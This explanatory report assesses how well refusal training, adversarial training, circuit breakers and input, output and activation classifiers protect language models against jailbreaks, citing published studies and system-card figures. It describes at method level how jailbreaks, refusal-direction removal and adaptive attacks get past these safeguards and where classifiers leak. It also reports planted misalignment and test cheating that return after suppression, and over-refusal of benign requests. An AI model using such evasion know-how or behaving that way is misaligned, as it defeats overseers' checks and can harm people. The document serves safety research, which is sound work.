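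A more recent test supports the view that a model updates its odds as it reads the prompt, but not that each sentence produces a constant gain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gave answers typical of an undesirable persona as the prompt included more examples of that persona. The paper modelled the log odds of such answers as b + gN^(1−d), where N is the number of examples, b is the starting point, g is the strength of the evidence, and d is how quickly additional examples lose their force. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the results.

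These diminishing returns make suppression more valuable than it is in the theorem's simplest form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 2 and d is 0.5. An attacker would need 48 examples to reach even odds if the behaviour's initial probability were one in a million, and 108 if it were one in a billion. Reducing the initial probability a thousandfold would therefore more than double the length of the prompt, whereas in the earlier example it added only half. An attacker could still paste in 108 examples fairly easily, and Bigelow and colleagues also found that behaviour changed suddenly once the evidence passed a certain point.

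Neither result shows how long an attacker would need to find a working prompt. The theorem limits the prompt's length, whereas the safety case of Clymer and colleagues depends on evasion time, and a short text can be very hard to find. A seven-sentence prompt with only a thousand candidates for each sentence has 10²¹ possible versions. A further theorem by Wolf and colleagues shows that most texts from the ill-behaved component would work if they were at least twice as long as the original bound, so someone who could sample from that component would hardly need to search. Outsiders can't sample from it and have to imitate it, and only tests with skilled people can show how long that takes.

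The guarantee also covers only the behaviour of the next sentence. An attacker who wants technical help needs long, accurate answers, but an ill-behaved sentence may be wrong or useless. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge, reweighting its components will not supply it.

The theorem would not apply to a behaviour with a probability of exactly zero, because log 1/α would be infinite and no amount of evidence can raise odds that start at zero. Refusal training can't reduce a behaviour's probability to zero in a standard language model, which gives every token some probability. A provider can discard the least probable tokens at each step, but a different prompt changes which tokens are discarded.

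However, a behaviour can have a probability above zero without being a practical danger. Suppose a model had never learned a certain procedure and would describe it correctly only by luck, with a probability of one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. With β at 2, an attacker would need a prompt of about 3,450 sentences for an even chance of getting the procedure, and would probably have had to write it out in the prompt by then. Removing knowledge, which Shah and colleagues call the ideal solution, could therefore make a behaviour unreachable in practice, though not strictly impossible. Making a model that has the knowledge a thousand or a million times less likely to comply does much less to put the behaviour out of reach.

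### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work on real products. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and some prompts make refusing conflict with the first two aims. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that its refusal training never covered, and answer it as it would any other.

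Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks worked on nearly all the test requests, including ones from the developers' own red teaming. When the researchers altered an attack so that it no longer created the conflict, it stopped working. This matters because almost any jailbreak can be explained afterwards by one problem or the other, so the explanations had to be tested on new predictions.

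Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives come from what developers train the model to do, which more computing power does not change. Mismatched generalisation may get worse, because a larger model picks up more abilities in pretraining and refusal training has to cover all of them. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since attackers can otherwise exploit abilities that the mechanisms lack.

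Both explanations are still in use. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for mismatched generalisation. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on both explanations, but calls them a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood".

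### Refusals in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. For Llama 2 and Gemma, they compared versions with and without safety training, measuring at each token how differently the two would continue a harmful answer. The differences were large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

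Versions of the models without safety training also gave far fewer harmful replies when the reply was started for them with the opening words of a refusal. The most effective opening cut the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. A model trained only on ordinary text can continue a refusal once one has begun, so safety training can appear to succeed by teaching little more than the opening. Similarly, once a harmful answer had begun, the chance that a safety-trained model would continue it rose from near zero to over 50%.

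Both main training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, so the model never sees one that begins halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so it rarely incurs a penalty for continuing one. Qi and colleagues showed that training on examples that switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer can make models more robust.

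Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model learns from an example, the push on each correct token is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it. A token at 10% therefore gets ninety times the push of a token at 99% (0.9 versus 0.01). If the rest of a refusal is almost certain once it has begun, nearly all the learning happens at the opening.

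The proof assumes that these later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama models that Lyu and colleagues measured, the tokens' probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 50%. The researchers reasonably reply that 50% is high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same thing. But training still pushes a token at 50% more than half as hard as one at 10%, so this effect probably explains only part of the pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow refusals as a known property of current models, though its training method spreads the change over more of the reply.

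### Refusal as a direction inside the model

A model's internal state as it processes text is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a particular pattern of change across those numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights, had a single direction that controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests and kept their other abilities largely intact. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous.

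A customer of a hosted model can't remove refusal this way, because doing so requires access to the model's internal state. The finding still matters for a misuse safety case, as evidence that training had made refusal largely separable from the knowledge it was supposed to protect. If the two had depended on the same mechanisms, removing refusal should have damaged the knowledge too.

Later research suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for 11 categories of refusal, with a shared core and features specific to each category. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, while Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent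 a request as harmful while answering it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful answer continues, so an activation classifier could detect them after refusal has failed.

Other studies trace refusal to small parts of the model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research that attributes safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It also cites a claim that changing a single neuron can bypass refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies a small set of attention heads that suppress refusal in models that reason at length before answering. Disabling these heads made the models refuse more often. A model that has learned to refuse can therefore still fail to do so because another part of it counteracts the refusal.

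Some safety training may do more than put a thin filter on top of an unchanged model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that researchers have found localised refusal only in particular models and under particular attacks, and that this does not show that training leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Most of the evidence also comes from open-weight models. Developers now need safeguards arguments for closed models, whose internal states outsiders can't examine and which may have had deeper training.

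### When suppressed behaviour returns

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked why only some prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour. They studied misalignment, in which a model behaves badly without being asked to, rather than misuse by an attacker. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. To limit this spread, they used inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model to behave badly during training and leaving out the instruction afterwards.

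With no special instruction, the smaller model gave misaligned answers only 1.2% of the time. Restoring the training instruction raised the rate to 48.1%, and some less direct prompts raised it too. Anyone who tested the model only under default conditions would have thought the behaviour was almost gone.

Some prompts that brought the behaviour back were worded differently from the training instruction. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar each prompt was to the training context, both in its text and in the internal state it produced. In the smaller model, the rate of misaligned answers correlated at 0.89 with similarity of internal state and at 0.67 with similarity of text. In the larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. The gap was much wider in a second experiment, in which the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters. In both models, the correlation was at least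 0.90 for internal state and slightly negative for text.

These are correlations, so they do not prove that the internal state causes the behaviour to return. The researchers had also deliberately put the bad behaviour into the models and suppressed it by a method other than refusal training. If suppressed answers to dangerous requests return in a similar way, a developer that looks only for prompts worded like known jailbreaks will miss some working jailbreaks.

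## How well refusal training holds on its own

A developer can measure what refusal training contributes by testing the model with its other safeguards switched off. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026. In one test, it sent the models biology requests from red-teaming, real use and synthetic data held out of training, and recorded how often they answered safely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds scores for Astra, a more capable model that the company released in September.

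| Biology requests | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Share of answers that were safe | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Share of answers that were safe | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Share answered without a needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

OpenAI described Sol's results as a slight regression in safety and a meaningful reduction in needless refusals. Unsafe answers to severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, while refusals of benign requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Developers can often improve one of these figures at the expense of the other. GPT-5.4, an earlier model, gave unsafe answers to only 3.9% of severe requests but refused 30% of benign ones. Astra's scores are more impressive because it gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of severe requests and refused 2.2% of benign ones.

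OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 against automated attackers that hold conversations with a model and adapt to its replies. OpenAI based the attackers' strategies on its own red-teaming. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so the more capable model was not noticeably harder to jailbreak.

OpenAI called these results directional rather than definitive. It expects them to vary more as the number of attempts grows, because the grader also has to judge every attempt correctly. If a grader mistook one safe answer in a hundred for a harmful one, even a model that always answered safely would pass a 50-attempt test only about 60% of the time.

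Sol did far worse on a set of jailbreak prompts that OpenAI later used to test Astra. Automated attackers wrote the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Without its production safeguards, Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology prompts. OpenAI notes that it expected low scores from the models these prompts were designed to beat, and that the figure does not represent real traffic. Sol's result is still roughly in line with an earlier Anthropic test, in which 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers.

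Any closer comparison between companies would be unreliable. OpenAI warns against comparing even its own scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing.

### Why an average refusal rate is the wrong number

Sol's scores of 94.3% and 10.3% both measure how it handles severe biology requests on its own. The difference comes largely from who chose the prompts. An attacker also chooses prompts, and a safety case like that of Clymer and colleagues depends on how long the attacker takes to find prompts that work, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

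The simplest estimate treats every request as an independent try. If a model answers safely with probability s, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in n tries is 1 − sⁿ. With s at 0.943, twelve tries give 1 − 0.943¹² = 0.506, or about an even chance. GPT-5.5 would reach an even chance after about 16 tries and Astra after about 350. A score that looks nearly perfect can therefore give little protection against someone willing to spend a quarter of an hour retrying.

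Real tries are not independent, so this calculation can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Suppose Sol gave unsafe answers 1% of the time to nine-tenths of severe requests and 48% of the time to the remaining tenth. The average would still be 5.7%, but someone who picked a request at random and repeated it twelve times would have a 20% chance of getting an unsafe answer, not 51%. Someone who knew which requests were in the weaker tenth would get an unsafe answer on about half of their tries. Attackers also learn from each refusal and change their wording, so their later tries may be more likely to succeed than their first.

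The test prompts are also harder than ordinary requests. The biology test includes red-teaming data, and OpenAI built a separate set of benchmarks around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. OpenAI reports that Sol gave disallowed answers to 5.2% of prompts in the sexual content category of those benchmarks. To estimate the rate in normal use, the company had Sol rewrite the last reply in each of a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. It forecast that about 0.07% of Sol's replies would contain disallowed sexual content, a rate more than 70 times lower.

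Such a forecast helps judge what ordinary users will encounter. But a safety case concerns people seeking harmful help, whose requests probably resemble the hard prompts more than the average ones. Their requests may be even harder, since these people can adapt to the model they are using.

An unsafe answer can also break the developer's policy without leading to harm, since it may be wrong, incomplete or already known to the attacker. OpenAI is less concerned about a single unsafe answer in biology because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated help over many steps.

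To illustrate what the measured scores could mean for such a long project, we can return to the invented attacker from the earlier example, who needs 200 answers and has a 6.07% chance of success with an unprotected assistant and a 0.50% chance without AI. We assume here that each try takes one minute, there are no bans, and the measured scores apply to every try.

| Model | Prompts the attacker uses | Safe answers | Evasion time for 200 answers | Chance of success |
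|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Severe requests from the refusal test | 94.3% | 58 hours | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Severe biology jailbreak prompts | 10.3% | 4 hours | 5.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Severe biology jailbreak prompts, with a new search for every answer | 98.2% | 185 hours | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same prompts, reusing the first one that works | 98.2% | 1 hour | 6.0% |

Sol's refusals would delay an attacker by only half a working day if the attacker already had prompts like those in OpenAI's jailbreak set. Writing those prompts might take considerable time, but other attackers could avoid that work if someone shared the prompts.

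Astra refuses 98.2% of prompts in both of its rows, but the chance of success is three times as high in one row as in the other. Its refusals remove almost none of the uplift in the row with the higher chance, and most of it in the other. To tell which row is closer to the truth, a developer would have to test whether the few prompts that succeeded also work on other requests, and record how long people took to find them.

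### Reasoning about a written policy

Ordinary refusal training shows a model examples of when to decline but doesn't explain the rules behind them. In deliberative alignment, a developer trains the model on a written safety policy and teaches it to reason about which parts apply before it answers. This should help with the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. A model that works out what the user is asking for in a disguised request can apply the relevant rule even if no training example looked similar.

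OpenAI trains its reasoning models to follow its policies in this way and says their reasoning makes them better at resisting jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol both reason before answering, yet they refused only 12.1% and 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreak prompts. Reasoning may well make them more resistant than models that answer immediately, but it was not enough to stop attackers who had set out to defeat such models.

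A policy that permits some kinds of biology and forbids others requires the model to judge what a request is for, using only the user's account. Better reasoning helps the model notice when that account makes no sense, but it helps much less when the account is false and plausible.

### Adversarial training and Astra

In adversarial training, a developer looks for prompts that defeat the model and trains it to refuse them, which extends refusal training to areas that ordinary examples miss. OpenAI has automated the search by training a model, GPT-Red, to keep finding new attacks. The company attributes Astra's high refusal rates to its robustness training, which includes adversarial training. It released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, later in September. This table shows how often each model refused the jailbreak prompts without its production safeguards.

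| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

These are the best published results in favour of relying on refusal training, but the comparison between old and new models overstates how much the new ones have improved. If two models each failed on 5% of all possible prompts, independently of each other, they would be equally easy to jailbreak. But if an attacker collected only prompts that defeated the first model, that model would refuse none of them and the second would refuse about 95%, entirely because of how the attacker chose the prompts.

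OpenAI took some precautions against this kind of error. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra cannot simply have memorised that attacker's methods. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt during a conversation, which OpenAI says were quite different from the ones used in training. Astra is therefore probably much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the size of the improvement is less clear because the fixed prompts were aimed at older models.

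Astra's lowest refusal rate is in cybersecurity, the field where it is most dangerous. It is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, someone who made eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of getting at least one past its refusals.

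OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, lists refusals as one layer of protection alongside classifiers, offline detection and action against attackers. When OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, it found some that got the model to help develop exploits even with the other safeguards running, and it had to add further protections.

Astra's training also includes a stricter mode, in which it refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI uses this mode for accounts it considers higher risk. This is a sensible way to reduce false positives for everyone else, but it makes part of the refusal training depend on a separate safeguard, OpenAI's assessment of accounts, so a malicious user who has not yet attracted attention gets the standard mode.

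### Circuit breakers and adaptive attacks

Circuit breakers are meant to make refusal less dependent on the opening words of a reply. The developer trains the model so that, when it begins to produce harmful content, its internal state moves away from the states that would let it continue. In principle this should work however the user words the request, because it acts on what the model is about to write.

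*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded against circuit breakers on every request tried from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the papers introducing the 12 had reported attack success rates close to zero.

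The original tests had mostly used either fixed lists of known attacks or automated searches that were not tailored to the defence. A developer can pass such tests without making the model much safer, for example by training it to recognise the attacks on the list. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected group of defences and tasks, at least one contestant succeeded in every case, whereas an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A model that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against people.

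The 12 defences included separate filters as well as changes to the model's training, and the attacks got past the filters too. The study therefore does not show that a developer could solve the problem just by moving safeguards outside the model.

Nasr and colleagues also did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, which is what a safety case most needs to know. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and a success rate of 100% could reflect an hour of work or a month. They argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of ordinary computers can break it in 24 hours. They are right by the standards of cryptography, but a novice may have neither the hardware nor the skill to use it. Such a defence could still delay novices, as long as nobody more capable shared the results.

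Nasr and colleagues found one hopeful precedent in research on image classifiers. Training classifiers on a fixed set of attacks worked badly, but training them on new attacks generated during training gave meaningful protection against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's automated search seems closer to the second approach than the training methods Nasr and colleagues broke were. This is another reason to take Astra's improvement seriously, though people can invent kinds of attack that no automated attacker has tried.

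### Suppression that survives further training

Training a model further, even for an unrelated purpose, can also weaken its safety training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, looked for a lasting way to suppress bad behaviour. They trained small models to misbehave, removed the behaviour by several methods, and then trained the models further to see whether it came back.

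Their own method, PEARL, builds on Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. They collected bad answers from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points, and had the model continue from there, rewarding it for recovering. They mixed this with training on answers the model wrote from the beginning, so it learned both to avoid starting a bad answer and to abandon one it had started.

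In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5% of the time. Ordinary training on good examples reduced this to 3.8%, and PEARL to 1.0%. They then trained the models on another 18,000 examples of insecure code. Harmful answers rose to 14.8% after the ordinary method but stayed below 2% after PEARL.

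PEARL was less successful when a specific cue triggered the bad behaviour. The researchers trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint towards a wrong answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL reduced cheating from 70.3% to 2.0%, but 2,000 new examples of cheating raised it to 21.8%. With ordinary training, cheating returned to 35.5%. In Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, ordinary training lasted better than PEARL after the same number of examples.

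Training on harmless data also weakened the suppression of cheating. After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, cheating in GPT-OSS-20B rose from 5.9% to 11.1% with ordinary training, and from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL. A developer that updates its model to improve its mathematics could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing. It would have to repeat its safety tests after each update, because the old refusal scores would apply only to the previous version.

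He and colleagues studied misbehaviour they had planted themselves, and they tested it with further training rather than jailbreak prompts. Users of a hosted model can normally only prompt it. Training a model to recover from the middle of a bad answer might also make it harder to jailbreak, but this experiment does not show by how much.

### Hiding a capability and removing it

Adversarial training, circuit breakers and PEARL all make a model less likely to use a capability, but none is designed to remove the underlying knowledge, which GPT-5.6 clearly still had. With the biology filters switched off, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Sol and a "railfree" version of it, presumably one without the usual refusals. According to OpenAI, one or the other achieved the highest scores to date on several expert-level biology benchmarks. The best result on a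 test of knowledge about human pathogens was 68.4%.

A jailbreak can get past a model's safeguards with little loss of capability. OpenAI tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with blocking turned off. Sol succeeded 83.0% of the time with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. An attacker using that jailbreak would have had almost the full ability of the model if nothing outside the model had intervened.

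A developer that removed a dangerous capability from its model could make an inability case instead of a safeguards case. Refusal scores cannot provide the evidence for an inability case, because a model that refuses every question on a biology test and a model that knows no biology would both fail. A jailbreak would help an attacker only with the first model.

Developers can try to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a finished model through further training, which is called unlearning. Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the areas where researchers have regularly broken published defences. He and colleagues tested a common unlearning method that trains a model away from its bad answers. In GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rate remained at 44.7%. In Qwen3-4B it fell to 0.6%, but the model also answered correctly only 0.7% of the questions that came with hints, so the low cheating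 rate reflected severe damage to the model rather than successful unlearning.

The alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and developers don't have to find and erase knowledge spread across billions of weights. This is difficult to do precisely, because the same facts may help with both vaccines and weapons. A capable model might also work out some of what is missing from related science. OpenAI already filters its training data to reduce harmful or sensitive content, but Sol's biology scores show that this filtering did not remove expert knowledge.

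Even successful filtering might not be enough for an inability case. Users can give a model documents that were missing from its training data, and many products let it search the web. Once the model has the filtered facts, it might still explain them, apply them to a particular problem and correct a user's mistakes. The developer would therefore need to test the filtered model with the documents and search tools that an attacker would have.

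## What input and output classifiers add

A developer that can't remove dangerous knowledge from its model can still use classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. Each classifier estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

Suppose a user disguises a request for help with a banned chemical as a question about something harmless. The input classifier scores the request before it reaches the model. If the disguise is good, the score stays below the threshold and the request goes through. The model may still refuse, but if the disguise works on the model too, it begins to answer.

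Most chat products stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to score an answer before it is complete. It updates the score with every token. The opening sentences might be general chemistry and score 5%, and a later one might describe a restricted procedure and raise the score to 90%. The system then stops the stream. The user keeps the text already shown and then sees a refusal or, in some products, an answer from a weaker model.

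### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published the best-documented system of this kind in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of written rules about what content the system should allow and block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025, a shorter account of the same work). The researchers found that they had to describe harmless content as well as harmful content to limit how often the classifiers block legitimate questions on the same subject.

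The researchers then used the rules to generate training data. They had a model without safety training write requests and answers in every category. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless text from other sources. A developer can cover a new danger by writing a rule for it and generating more examples, without waiting for real attackers to supply them.

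The researchers used this data to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole request, while the output classifier reads only the answer. The researchers therefore also trained the input classifier to block requests that would make the answer unintelligible to the output classifier. At each token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. Late in training, the researchers graded it on its highest prediction so far instead of its latest one, because a system that has stopped an answer can't reverse the decision.

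The prototype that human testers attacked was impractically strict and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. For the automated test, the researchers built a more usable version that covered chemical weapons. They generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts based on ten forbidden questions, including kinds of attack missing from the training data. They kept only prompts that drew harmful answers from a model without safety training.

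The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone, and 4.4% with the classifiers added. No single way of altering the requests worked on all ten questions. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, including at least two harmful ones. This is a low bar, so some successes would have been of little use to an attacker.

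The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The average conversation contained about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. That increase was not statistically significant, although Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry.

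The main test judged complete answers, but a user of a streaming product sees part of an answer before the classifier stops it. In a separate check, the researchers cut each answer off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 of 10,000 attempts, the user would already have seen something harmful. Counting these as successes would raise the success rate from 4.4% to roughly 5.6%.

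### A cheaper second generation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the first design. Some requests looked harmless until the model began to answer them, and some answers looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Human testers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt, but the system cost 50% more to run.

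To reduce compute, the researchers arranged classifiers in two stages. The first classifier, which uses less compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. In the initial version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which ran on only about 10% of the traffic. The first classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the total compute (0.33 out of 0.43).

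The final version replaces the cheap classifier with an activation classifier, which costs almost nothing because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. At each token it calculates:

z = w·a + b

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of numbers in the model's internal state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion weights. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

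A single odd token could easily trigger a detector this simple, so the researchers trained it on the average of z over 16 tokens. Suppose z is 8 for one token and −2 for the other fifteen. Without averaging, p would briefly exceed 99.9% and the system would raise a false alarm. The average of z is about −1.4, which gives a p of about 20%. The researchers also made training depend mostly on the tokens that the detector scored as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise it would have learned to give a medium score to every harmless opening that might lead to a harmful answer.

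In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The activation classifier passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the first stage had flagged every exchange it passed on for refusal, the rate would have been about 110 times as high. The table compares the four designs, using Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original system as the baseline.

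| Design | Computing cost, relative to the original | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Activation classifier, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the original's 0.38% rate from the 2025 paper. Measured against the 0.073% in the table, the drop is only about 32%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The improvement in computing requirements is clearer. Anthropic puts them at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, so a developer has little financial reason to leave its classifiers out.

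### Pausing an answer in GPT-5.6

OpenAI added activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July 2026. If the model's internal state suggests that a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the response while a separate system checks the content. The response resumes if the check finds nothing harmful and ends otherwise. A false alarm therefore causes a short delay instead of a refusal. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model, because the same content produces different internal patterns in different models.

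OpenAI also scans all GPT-5.6 conversations in two stages. Fast classifiers first identify conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A safety reasoner, an AI model trained to apply OpenAI's list of threats, then blocks any answer it places in a high-risk category. This system blocks some dual-use help that the models' refusal training permits, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. OpenAI can relax these extra restrictions for vetted users without retraining the models.

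Using two stages reduces false positives but can let more harmful answers through, because the system blocks an answer only if both stages flag it. For example, if the first stage flagged 99% of harmful answers and the second confirmed 95% of those, the system would block about 94%, fewer than either stage would catch alone. Anthropic's design partly avoids this by combining the two stages' scores for exchanges that reach the second stage. It gives a weight of 0.55 to the first stage's activation classifier and 0.45 to the second stage's exchange classifier, so a high enough activation score can block an answer that the exchange classifier would have allowed. Under either design, harmful answers that the first stage doesn't flag still get through.

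### The safety margin of Claude Fable 5

A classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmful requests have the same spread around a mean of 4. A threshold of 3 would block 0.13% of harmless requests and miss 16% of harmful ones. Lowering it to 2 would block 2.3% of harmless requests and miss 2.3% of harmful ones. If a jailbreak then reduced the score of every harmful request by 2 points, a threshold of 2 would miss 50% of them and a threshold of 3 would miss 84%.

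For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately chose a strict threshold. It calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. To get through, a request has to look clearly safe. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
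| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

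The second category shows a limit that better classifiers would not remove. A security professional and a criminal may send the same request, but only the professional has the target owner's permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation must block both requests or allow both.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), this applies to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model to imitate Fable 5). Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. For flagged requests, Anthropic can therefore return to something like an inability argument about Opus 4.8. The argument is incomplete because Anthropic had already decided that the older Claude Opus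 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4.8 must still be safe to use for the requests it receives.

The fallback also makes false positives less disruptive, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. That makes a wide margin easier to defend commercially. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6. It says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and it lets users retry blocked prompts on less capable models.

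Users still noticed the margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, and gives the question "What is protein?" as an example. Tech Jacks Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger the fallback on average. Outsiders had not verified this figure, and biologists and security engineers would encounter the filters far more often than average.

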